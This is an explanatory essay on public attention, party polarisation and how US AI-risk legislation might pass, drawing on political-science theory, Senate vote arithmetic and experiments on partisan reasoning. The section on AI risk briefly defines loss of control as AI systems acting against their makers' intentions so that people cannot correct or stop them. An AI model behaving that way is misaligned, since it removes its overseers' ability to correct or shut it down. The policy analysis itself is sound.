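# Public Attention, Party Polarisation and the Governance of AI Risk, with a Test of the Lessons from Climate Policy

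## What salience and polarisation are, and why they matter for AI rules

People who want laws to address the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about tactics. Some want AI risk to become a big public issue, because legislators rarely act on things that voters ignore. Others fear that in the United States a big public issue soon becomes a party issue, as climate change did, and then stalls in Congress. The disagreement involves both how much people care about an issue and how far apart the parties are on it, which people tend to conflate in ordinary speech.

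### Salience

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they judge politicians or vote. It is separate from their opinion on the issue. If two neighbours both want stricter rules on pesticides, but only one ever chooses a candidate on those grounds, pesticides are salient only for that neighbour.

Political scientists often express this in a model of voting. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out a version which, without its error term, looks like this:

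$$U_i = a + B\sum_{j} b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|^{x}$$

Here $U_i$ is how much voter *i* likes a politician, $S_{ij}$ is where the voter stands on issue *j*, and $Q_j$ is where the politician stands. $B$ is negative, so distance between the two reduces support, and the exponent $x$ allows large distances to reduce it disproportionately more. The weights $b_{ij}$ are salience. They add up to 1 for each voter, so an issue can gain weight only if others lose it.

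Nobody can observe those weights directly. Pollsters mostly ask an open question about the most important problem facing the country, but Wlezien argues that the answers mix up how much people care about an issue with how badly it is going. He says an issue is a problem when people are not getting what they want. An "important problem" is therefore weight multiplied by the distance between what people want and what they get, and it can shrink because things are going well. Someone who cares deeply about defence will name inflation in peacetime. In American data from 1973 to 2000 he found, as expected, that mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened, whether or not anyone had come to care about it more. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, still found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory, and according to Good Authority, a political science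 site for general readers, researchers have no universally accepted way to measure it.

Estimates of how much Americans care about AI depend heavily on the question asked. In autumn 2026, about 1% named computers or technology in answer to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* question. Yet *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Both figures can be right, because Gallup's question makes AI compete with everything else on a person's mind, while the exit poll asked about AI directly.

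### Polarisation, of two kinds

Issue polarisation is the distance between the parties' positions on an issue. It is called elite polarisation among politicians, as when nearly every Democrat in Congress votes for a bill and nearly every Republican votes against it. Among voters it is called mass polarisation, which pollsters usually report as a partisan gap. If 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour a law, the gap is 30 percentage points. In the model above, elite polarisation is the distance between the two parties' values of $Q$, and mass polarisation is the distance between their supporters' average values of $S$. The weights $b$ can rise or fall while both distances stay the same.

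Scholars broadly agree that American politicians have moved apart, but they disagree about whether voters have. According to a 2019 review by Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, some researchers point to a near doubling between 1972 and 2004 of the average ideological distance between ordinary Democrats and ordinary Republicans, while others answer that the median citizen remains a centrist on most issues. Fiorina takes the second view in *Has the American Public Polarized?* and argues that people mistake sorting for polarisation. Sorting means that voters' views match their party's more closely than before. If half of a hundred voters favour a rule and half oppose it, and both parties are evenly mixed, the partisan gap is zero. If people then switch parties until all the supporters are in one and all the opponents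 in the other, the gap rises to 100 points, though nobody has changed their mind about the rule. A widening partisan gap on AI would therefore need checking to see whether it reflected sorting or changed opinions.

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party and its supporters, whatever the issue. The usual gauge is a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Iyengar and colleagues put the average difference between a person's own party and the opposing one at 22.64 degrees in 1978 and 40.87 in 2016, and the growth came from colder feelings towards the opponents. A homelier example is marriage. In 1960 only 4–5% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party; by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. (Some of that is distaste for politics at the dinner table: the objections fall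 sharply when the survey describes the future in-law as someone who rarely talks about it.)

Iyengar and colleagues treat this hostility as largely distinct from disagreement over policy, and note that it can grow while policy differences shrink. It can still affect people's views on new issues. Most people have no settled view on outside audits of AI developers, for example, and may adopt one from a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. If they dislike the other party enough, they may oppose audits simply because that party supports them.

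Politicisation is the process by which parties come to contest an issue openly. British membership of the European Union is a clear example. For long stretches, ministers and officials handled it while most citizens paid little attention. By the 2015 general election, the parties were fighting over whether to hold a referendum, and in 2016 the country voted to leave. Salience rose, opinion hardened, and many more people and groups joined the argument. These changes often happen together, so it is easy to treat them as one.

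Salience and polarisation can occur separately, though, as some American issues show. The percentages are the shares of Americans who named each issue to Gallup in autumn 2026.

| | Parties far apart | Parties close, or divided within themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Immigration (9%) | The cost of living (17%) |
| **Low salience** | Gun control (no mentions) | Changing the clocks twice a year |

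The placings are rough. Democrats and Republicans agree that prices are too high but disagree about the cure, so the placing of the cost of living reflects a shared worry more than a shared programme. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a survey of 10,492 people since 2023 that supports this reading. The economy and inflation topped the list in both parties, but the parties differed over whether climate change, immigration or gun control was the country's chief problem. Gun control also shows the weakness of Gallup's question, because some gun owners vote on little else and would still tell a pollster that the main problem is inflation. Many people have strong opinions about the clocks, but those opinions have little to do with party.

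### What the rules would be about

Binding policy means a statute, regulation or treaty with legal force and a penalty for breaking it. For example, a law that fines carmakers for leaving out seat belts is binding, while a joint promise by carmakers to fit them is a voluntary commitment.

"AI risk" covers harms ranging from catastrophes to problems in daily life. The catastrophic risks are misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a biological weapon, and loss of human control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. These worries centre on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The everyday harms include job losses, fraud, fake sexual images and chatbots that harm children. The politics of everyday and catastrophic harms will probably differ. Parents can testify about what happened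 to a child, and a dispute over lost jobs fits easily into the parties' existing disagreement about wages and welfare, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims who can testify. In Wlezien's terms, people might think the risk of catastrophe important without yet experiencing it as a problem, and the standard survey question would then miss most of their concern.

Officials already divide the risks along these lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wants states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress for a similar split in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's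 *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Voters worried about chatbots may therefore need their state legislature to act, while those worried about runaway systems may need Congress to.

### How a bill becomes law in the United States

A federal bill normally begins in a committee of the House of Representatives or the Senate, where the chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills never leave committee. AI falls under the jurisdiction of many committees. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, would not rule out creating a special AI panel. But Lau and colleagues relay a report from the news site Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

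A bill that leaves committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes on it. In the House a simple majority is enough, and Democrats will have one after the elections of November 2026, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173. Final passage in the Senate also takes a simple majority, but on most bills senators cannot reach that vote until 60 of the 100 agree to end debate, a step known as cloture. Blocking a bill by withholding those votes is called a filibuster, and it no longer requires anyone to keep talking. Nominations and budget measures are exempt from the 60-vote threshold, as Greene explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republican votes to end debate on nearly everything else.

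*Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion piece in The New Republic, predicts that the fourth Republican needed to pass almost any Democratic priority will not vote for it, because whoever cast the deciding vote would face a well-financed challenger in the next primary. Much of that money flows through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The New Republic is a magazine of the left, and the piece's examples are health insurance and the minimum wage, over which the parties have fought for decades. A large part of the dispute over tactics is whether AI is, or will become, that sort of issue.

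The Constitution does not mention the 60-vote threshold, and a majority of senators could abolish it. The outgoing Republican leader, John Thune, declined to do so despite pressure from President Trump, as Cole recounts in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*, and Democrats are now split on the same question. Even without the threshold, the president could veto what Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every seat is filled and every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats are about 31 and 11 short. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) therefore argues that even the most sweeping Senate reform may change little until the next presidential term begins in 2029. Passing an AI statute before then would take either Trump's acquiescence or dozens of Republican votes. Mass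 polarisation affects its chances only indirectly, through what Republican politicians think their own voters will punish.

States are also making their own AI laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by one trade group's count (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes states continuing to pursue regulation six months after the president warned them against it.

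Congress can displace state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called pre-emption. A federal *ceiling* forbids states to demand more than the federal rule does. A federal *floor* lets stricter state laws stand, as with the minimum wage, which states may set above the national figure. Courts may also find that a state law is pre-empted because it conflicts with a federal scheme, even if no statute expressly pre-empts it. The technology industry wants a single national rule, arguing that fifty sets of requirements are costly and sometimes contradictory. Opponents reply that a weak federal ceiling is worse than no national rule, because it removes the state laws and puts little in their place.

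As of late November 2026, no federal statute had settled the matter for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other means. An executive order that December set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws. A legislative framework followed in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to erase state law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according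 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November the Democrat, Lori Trahan, instead proposed a federal minimum that states could exceed, and Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author had not yet signed on.

### Three questions

Controversy may help or hinder binding policy. The argument for avoiding it is that experts and legislators may be able to agree on rules that a public fight would prevent. But organised interests have most influence over policymaking that few voters follow, known as quiet politics, and for AI those interests include the companies that the rules would bind. A focusing event, which is a sudden accident or scandal, can also draw public attention to a problem whether or not campaigners want it to.

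Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. Psychologists call it identity-protective cognition when the aim is to keep one's views in line with one's group. If partisans reason this way about most things, information about AI risk could push the parties apart once each has taken a side. If they mostly follow evidence, but hear different evidence or trust different sources, a partisan gap should be easier to close.

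Campaigners on AI cite climate policy as a warning, but its lessons may not transfer. The two issues differ in who would bear the costs of regulation, how soon people would feel the harm, and where the parties stood when the debate began.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where climate polarised more sharply than elsewhere, AI has become an election issue, and researchers can draw on surveys that have repeated the same questions for decades. The country is also unusual in how many people see politics as its biggest problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that when Gallup asked people in 107 countries in 2025 to name their nation's biggest problem, politics came first in only nine, including the United States, and only Taiwan had a clearly higher share than the American one. Political institutions differ between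 countries too. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can usually pass a law without opposition votes, so a partisan gap that would block a bill in the US Senate may do little to hinder one in Britain or Denmark.

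## Theories of how public attention helps or blocks regulation

People who argue about tactics in AI policy rely on political science that mostly predates the AI industry. Some of it explains how public attention can break organised interests' control over a policy, which encourages those who want a public fight. The rest explains why attention fades, provokes a backlash or polarises the parties. These theories conflict less than people who cite them tend to suppose, because they mostly describe different stages in the life of a law.

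### Widening the fight

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that who wins a political fight depends on who joins it, because any newcomer changes the balance of forces. The side that is winning a small fight wants to keep it small, which he called the "privatization" of conflict, and the losing side wants to bring in outsiders, which he called its "socialization". He saw pressure on government as a sign that privatisation had failed, since people turn to public authority after losing in private.

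A hypothetical dispute shows how this might work for AI. A researcher asks a developer to let outsiders test a new model before release. In a private meeting, the developer has the engineers, the data and the right to refuse. If the researcher brings in parents' groups, insurers and a senator, the developer can no longer end the matter by refusing, even if none of them understands the tests.

Schattschneider also thought that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing was to deny it an arena, or a public agency with power to act on it. He listed localism among the ideas that keep conflicts small and expected national politics to widen them, yet in the fight over pre-emption of state AI laws, the technology industry is the side asking for a national rule. His point about arenas may explain why, since a weak federal ceiling would keep the issue out of fifty state legislatures without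 giving any federal body much power over it.

Publicity does not always help regulation, though. In one of Schattschneider's examples, opponents of public housing pushed for local referendums on housing projects because they expected to gain from making the policy more visible. He also warned that conflicts compete for the public's attention and loyalty, and he thought the greatest danger to any conflict was a bigger, irrelevant one. A campaign for AI audits could lose public attention to a war or a bank failure, or become absorbed into the general fight between Republicans and Democrats. Schattschneider presented these ideas as a way of looking at politics and said that nobody can prove such a view, so they are more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence.

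Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) made part of the idea testable. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely take an interest in the rules, parties and legislatures mostly stay away, and organised managers get to write the rules. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

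A later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), explains where business gets its advantage. Governments hand technical questions to committees of experts, and firms employ or appoint many of those experts. Business leaders also move in the same circles as politicians. Voters could overrule the result, but their attention is limited, and politicians respond only when they think voters are watching. Groups with less money can therefore win on issues where they get press coverage. Rules on testing frontier models seem prone to quiet politics, because the subject is technical and many of the people who understand it work for AI companies.

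Noisy politics has a mixed record. In Switzerland, public attention reduced the advantage of business associations without removing it. They lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. In Britain after the financial crisis, once it was clear that the government would force structural changes on large banks, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each defended its own. AI developers might split in the same way if a law began to look inevitable, since a firm that already pays for outside tests has less to lose from a rule requiring them.

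Culpepper also describes a kind of business power that public attention may not weaken. Governments are lenient with companies whose investment they depend on, even when those companies don't lobby. Irish governments of different parties kept their bargain with American technology firms through decades of upheaval. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while German carmakers kept their good terms. A government that thinks its economy or army depends on AI developers might likewise spare them and let public anger fall on somebody else.

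He adds that attention evens the odds only when people get the same news. This is a serious limit in the United States, where viewers of different channels may be equally worried about AI but blame different culprits and press for different laws.

### Openings and sudden change

None of this explains timing. John Kingdon tried to explain it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using interviews about health and transport with people in and around the federal government. He described three mostly separate "streams". In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps after an accident or a bad set of figures. In the second, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone else is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

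A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the streams of problems, policies and politics. Someone has to connect them, usually a person who already has a proposal and has been looking for an occasion to promote it. Windows close quickly, because another crisis arrives or officials feel they have dealt with the matter.

An AI accident that frightened people would therefore not determine which law Congress considered. It might take up licensing, liability, a halt to new data centres or tighter military secrecy, and much would depend on which proposal already had a text and a sponsor. In Kingdon's terms, drafting a bill and waiting quietly for such an event is a strategy, but the bill's supporters would still need the public attention that the event brought.

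Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), examined why policies stay much the same for decades and then change abruptly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Congress cannot attend to everything, so it leaves most subjects to a few committees, agencies and interest groups, which can keep control as long as outsiders think well of their work. Critics weaken that control by changing the policy's image and by taking the dispute to a new forum, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee. Each new forum brings new coverage, which attracts more politicians and makes the next step easier.

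Civilian nuclear power was their best-known case. In the 1950s, people associated it with progress and cheap electricity, and an agency and a congressional committee that both supported the industry controlled policy. By the 1970s, the public had come to associate it with accidents and waste, and many more bodies influenced policy.

Abrupt policy change may not go the way the people who started it wanted. American gun politics became far more partisan after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from marksmanship and hunting towards defending the right to bear arms. Since then, some states have let people carry guns without a permit, while others have passed "red-flag" laws that allow courts to take guns from people who pose a danger. People who hope for abrupt change in AI policy therefore run some risk that it will loosen regulation.

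### Boredom and satisfaction

In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. First, experts worry about a problem but the public does not. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the country can soon fix the problem. Third, people discover what a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the problem's causes. For example, millions of people like the cars that cause smog. Fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Fifth, the problem receives less attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

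Some problems do not go through this cycle. Downs expected the cycle mainly where most people do not suffer much from the problem themselves, where a majority or a powerful minority gains from its causes, and where the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting. Chatbots that harm some children fit this fairly well, since far more people use the products than suffer from them. Mass unemployment would fit badly, because most voters would feel it or know someone who did.

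Catastrophic risk is harder to fit into Downs's account. Downs observed that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than when it does, which makes fading interest less worrying. The danger from frontier AI, however, could keep growing after the public loses interest.

Advocates can still have reason to seek public attention under Downs's cycle. He wrote that the agencies and programmes a government sets up at the peak almost always persist and often keep having some effect. His own example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind the War on Poverty, was gone by 1975. But Head Start, a preschool programme that began there, still runs, as does the Environmental Protection Agency, which dates from the wave of environmental concern in 1970. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that organisational activity in government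 peaked during or immediately after the peak of public concern. This timing does not prove that concern caused the activity, since officials sometimes stir up concern themselves. It does fit the advice that advocates usually take from Downs, which is to get lasting measures through before public attention fades.

Success can also reduce the pressure for more. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to the device on the wall that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. In his model, $R$ is how much more policy people want, $P^*$ is the level they prefer and $P$ is the level they have:

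$$R = P^* - P \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta R = \Delta P^* - \Delta P$$

Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, that the public wants AI rules at level 6 and the current rules are at level 2. Demand for more regulation is then 4. If a law raises the rules to 5, demand falls to 1, and if it raises them to 8, demand falls to −2, meaning people want less regulation. A pollster who asked only whether people wanted "more regulation" would report a collapse in support, even though nobody had changed their mind about the right level.

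Wlezien tested the model on American public spending. Since 1973, surveys had asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, welfare, health, education, the environment and big cities. He subtracted the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little", then compared changes in this measure with changes in the money Congress appropriated between 1977 and 1991. He had no direct measure of how much spending people wanted, so for defence he substituted Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. He found that demand for more spending fell when appropriations rose.

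He expected this only where policy is clear and people follow it, and AI rules are much less visible than a defence budget. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, explain how opinion could respond anyway. They think most people do not track policy at all, but infer it from which party holds the White House and from knowing that Democrats generally favour more government. Opinion then moves to the left under Republican presidents and to the right under Democratic ones. This works only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides. Where they usually agree, as on the space agency's budget, people cannot infer policy from who is president, and opinion does not follow changes of party.

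If AI becomes a partisan issue, public demand for regulation should grow under a Republican president and cool once a Democrat who might sign a law takes office, which is a problem for anyone waiting for a friendlier president. Atkinson and colleagues expect people to react to the president and not to Congress, so the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 should not by themselves reduce demand much. Some of the current demand for AI rules may also be a reaction to President Trump, in which case it is a poor guide to what the public will want in 2029.

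### Why parties take opposite sides

Voters often trust one party more than the other on an issue. Political scientists say that this party "owns" the issue, and it benefits when voters think about it. A party can own an issue even when both parties have the same goal, such as cutting crime. But ownership gives the other party reasons to change the subject, attack the owner's plan or avoid helping the owner achieve a popular success. A minority party that votes for the majority's law may improve the law but lose the next election because of it.

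Frances Lee's *Beyond Ideology* (2009) found evidence of this kind of rivalry in the Senate. Senators divided more sharply along party lines once a president had put a subject on his agenda, even when it had little to do with left and right. Voters tend to divide later. Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) found that the parties in Congress moved apart on civil rights first, and their supporters followed in the years afterwards.

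A law's party label may have little to do with its content. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Its requirement that individuals buy insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the plan as a whole resembled one that Mitt Romney, a Republican, had proposed in Massachusetts. Americans still saw it as decisively liberal, because a Democratic president championed it and almost only Democrats voted for it. A bill on AI audits could get a party label in the same way, even if its text stayed the same. Psychological experiments can test how readily individual voters follow such cues.

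Views on AI do not yet divide neatly by party. Populists on both the left and the right distrust large technology companies, and both parties have members who want to help the industry grow. Schattschneider quotes the sociologist E. A. Ross's older argument that a society with many divisions running in different directions is safer than one split along a single line, because each quarrel interferes with the others. On that view, AI could continue to divide both parties for a long time. Schattschneider was less hopeful because he thought the most intense quarrels determine how people divide on the others, and in American politics today the most intense is plainly the one between the parties.

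### A worked example

The theories bear on different steps in making a law, and some arithmetic shows how much the steps matter. The chance of a lasting law is roughly

$$P(\text{lasting law}) = P(\text{reaches a vote}) \times P(\text{passes once there}) \times P(\text{survives the next government})$$

Each probability assumes that the step before has succeeded. Every figure in this table is invented.

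| Route | Reaches a vote | Passes once there | Both | Survives | Lasting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| Noisy and partisan | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Noisy and cross-party | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.432 |

If we ignore whether a law survives, a partisan fight scores 0.06 and a quiet campaign 0.04, because a bill with a poor chance of passing is still better than one that never leaves committee. Including survival reverses the order, with 0.030 for the partisan fight and 0.036 for the quiet campaign. With these figures, the partisan route does better only if its laws survive more than two-thirds as often as quiet ones. The gap between either route and the cross-party one is far larger than the gap between the two, so the main question is whether a campaign can attract public attention without becoming partisan.

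Partisan laws can be harder to repeal than the table indicates. In 2017, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but their attempt to repeal parts of Obama's health law failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. Executive orders are much easier to undo. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, which required no vote in Congress.

The 0.80 success rate for quiet bills is also hard to interpret, because congressional leaders tend to bring an obscure bill to the floor only when they already expect it to pass. The rate therefore does not show that obscurity helped, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened to the bills that leaders did not bring to the floor.

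The second step depends on votes. In a Senate of 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, a bill supported by 70% of each party's senators gets 39.2 + 30.8 = 70 votes. A bill supported by 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans gets 53.2 + 4.4 = 57.6, a clear majority but two or three votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. With the same Democratic support, it would need seven Republicans, or about 16% of them, to reach 60.

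The president's veto makes the difference larger. Support of 70% in both parties would give about 304 votes in a full House and 70 in the Senate, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. With the lopsided split, a House of 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans would give about 263 votes, enough to pass the bill but too few to override a veto. In a state where one party holds the governorship and a comfortable majority, and where a simple majority can pass bills, the lopsided split would be enough to enact a law. Polarisation is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a federal law on catastrophic risks than to a state law on chatbots.

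### The dispute among people who work on AI policy

Advocates of mass pressure start from the 0.05 figure. If voters give AI no weight, a politician loses nothing by siding with the industry, while opposing it may be risky because super PACs can fund a challenger. Experts who meet companies in private can request concessions but can't compel them. Schattschneider's theory implies that they should bring more people into the conflict, and Culpepper's implies that business would then have less of an advantage. Advocates who think dangerous systems are only a few years away add that there is no time for slow discussions among specialists.

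Some would go further and openly join the left. They say that safety-minded people kept their distance from the left and so never learned its suspicion of commercial motives. They add that many of these people then took jobs at AI companies and helped the companies race one another.

Building mass pressure from one side of politics because that side is easier to recruit has two problems. First, no alliance with one party can supply 60 senators in the new Congress, let alone the votes to override a veto before 2029. Second, a good part of the left thinks AI is largely hype, and people who believe the technology does not work have little reason to demand tests of whether it could escape human control. Neither problem counts against mass pressure that draws in both parties.

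Others worry most that AI regulation will become identified with one party. Their best argument is that a quiet campaign can become a loud one within weeks, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a party label from an issue. Once one party is firmly opposed, 41 senators can block a bill indefinitely, and neither party governs long enough to make the other irrelevant. Advocates would also lose the allies they already have among Republican politicians, such as Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis, who have voiced worries about AI.

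People in this camp know that asking a government to regulate rich companies is political, but they want campaigners to engage only in the politics that the cause requires. They advise campaigners to brief journalists of different leanings, cultivate supporters in both parties and keep quiet about unrelated issues such as housing or the Middle East. They also want developers to share reports of safety incidents, so that politicians at least argue from the same facts.

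These steps take little effort, but they may not be enough, because campaigners do not control whether an issue gets a partisan label. Companies that would benefit from deadlock can pay to promote one, and politicians looking for an enemy can also attach one. "Regulate the tech companies" already sounds left-wing to many Americans, and "beat China" sounds right-wing. Caution can also lead campaigners to ask only for things that nobody would oppose, which avoids a partisan gap but achieves little if no bill results.

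Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, worries instead in *Seductive Salience* that attention will bring the wrong laws. Leicht expects that once an aspect of AI becomes a big political issue, policy on it will depend more on the general mood than on the merits of any proposal. Voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it. They will notice a local layoff more easily than a small rise in national productivity, and the gravest risks may come without clear warning. Leicht also expects politicians to attach AI to the causes they already have. In Leicht's account, this is how Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporations, came to favour a pause in AI development, and how Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, became a critic of AI developers.

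Leicht thinks public attention is useful in some cases. Large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs could never pass without it, so he would prepare good proposals and wait for attention to surge. Attention is also effective at blocking policies. The campaigns against a moratorium on state AI laws united Nashville artists with guests on the right-wing programme *War Room* who fear that AI will destroy humanity. These groups only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium. To write a law, they would have to agree on what it should contain, and Leicht sees the coalition already splitting over this.

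For frontier safety rules and international treaties, Leicht would keep the public out for as long as possible, because a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. Heavy-handed rules might push companies to use their strongest models only inside their laboratories, where the public has less control over them. The worked example does not account for this objection because it counts every law as equally valuable. Suppose a precise law is worth 10 and a clumsy one −2. The quiet route is then worth 0.036 × 10 = 0.36, and the noisy cross-party route, which had looked by far the best, is worth 0.432 × −2 = −0.86.

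The objection depends heavily on that minus sign. In the table, a noisy cross-party law is twelve times as likely as a quiet one, so it needs to be worth only a twelfth as much to have equal expected value. Leicht's case is therefore strong if public attention turns useful laws into harmful ones or destroys the chance of cross-party support, but weak if attention only makes laws a bit crude. Leicht also concedes that advocates who think catastrophe is already very likely will accept a bigger gamble.

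Leicht responds to the objection that companies will spend heavily against any rule, leaving advocates no choice but to go public. He argues that firms should see that refusing to compromise now will bring them something worse later, and that the reformers have money and good connections in Washington, unlike the small charities that once took on the tobacco companies. Culpepper's work gives this some support, since powerful Danish trade unions, and not only employers, benefit from quiet politics.

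But a threat of public anger works only if the public might become angry, so Leicht's quiet negotiators would be relying on the louder campaigners whom he criticises. Negotiating out of public view may also be getting harder, since the NBC exit poll suggests that AI in general is already a public issue. Leicht's plan could still work for narrower subjects that most voters have not heard of, such as the terms of a safety test.

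Leicht admits that the democratic objection troubles him too. He answers that elected representatives may try to settle a matter and let voters judge the result at the next election. That is reasonable unless the talks produce nothing. Voters would then have no result to judge and would have lost the years when they might have demanded action.

### Evidence that would decide between them

A sudden incident tests these theories better than a simple comparison of famous and obscure AI bills, because it raises attention regardless of how well a bill was doing. The comparison would mislead, since bills often become famous because people are already fighting over them. If bills on the same subject as the incident then reach a vote more often and keep their Republican sponsors, that supports the theory that mass pressure helps regulation. If the sponsors leave as Democrats take up the cause, the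 evidence favours those who fear a partisan label. Message tests and repeated surveys can show whether voters respond in the same way, so long as researchers separate people who change their opinion from people who change their party.

To test Leicht's argument, researchers would have to record what specialists wanted before an issue became prominent and compare it with the law that followed. His claim about the public mood is easier to check. If it is right, hostility to AI should rise with unemployment or prices even where AI has had little effect on either. Evidence on whether laws survive will take longest to gather, because a law must first pass and then face a government that dislikes it.

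## Experiments on whether partisans bend evidence towards their side

People who worry that AI rules will acquire a party label assume that voters will follow the label even when the evidence points the other way. Psychologists and political scientists have tested that assumption on welfare, gun control, oil drilling and climate change. They broadly agree that party labels change opinions but disagree about why. The reason matters because it affects whether facts would still persuade anyone once the parties had taken sides.

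### How motivated reasoning works

A cattle rancher in Oklahoma who reads a news report linking a drought to climate change may only want to know whether the report is right, which psychologists call an accuracy goal. If he would like the report to be wrong, he has a directional goal, meaning that he prefers one conclusion before he has looked at the evidence.

He thinks of himself as fair-minded, so he needs reasons for what he wants to believe. He starts with a selective search, looking up old droughts and stopping when he finds a terrible one in the 1930s, without checking the temperature records. He then goes through the alarming report for mistakes but lets a reassuring one pass, which is biased weighing. He feels that he reached his belief through honest inquiry.

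*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains where the directional goal comes from. The rancher's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does him no harm. But if he disagrees with his neighbours, he could lose their trust and perhaps some business. Identity-protective cognition therefore makes sense for him. But if everyone reasons this way, the country is slower to agree on facts that all sides need.

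Kahan and colleagues think partisans bend evidence towards their side on few subjects. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether phones give off dangerous radiation, because neither belief marks anyone as a member of a group. Where a belief does mark membership, their theory predicts that the best reasoners will be furthest apart, because people use their reasoning to defend their group. If partisans disagreed out of ignorance instead, those who understood science best would disagree least.

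### Party labels and the content of a policy

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave 79 American students with strong political views what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month for at most 18 months and offered little else. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. The report also claimed that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

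On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when they did not. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's support. Yet when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they rated the details of the plan at 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25.

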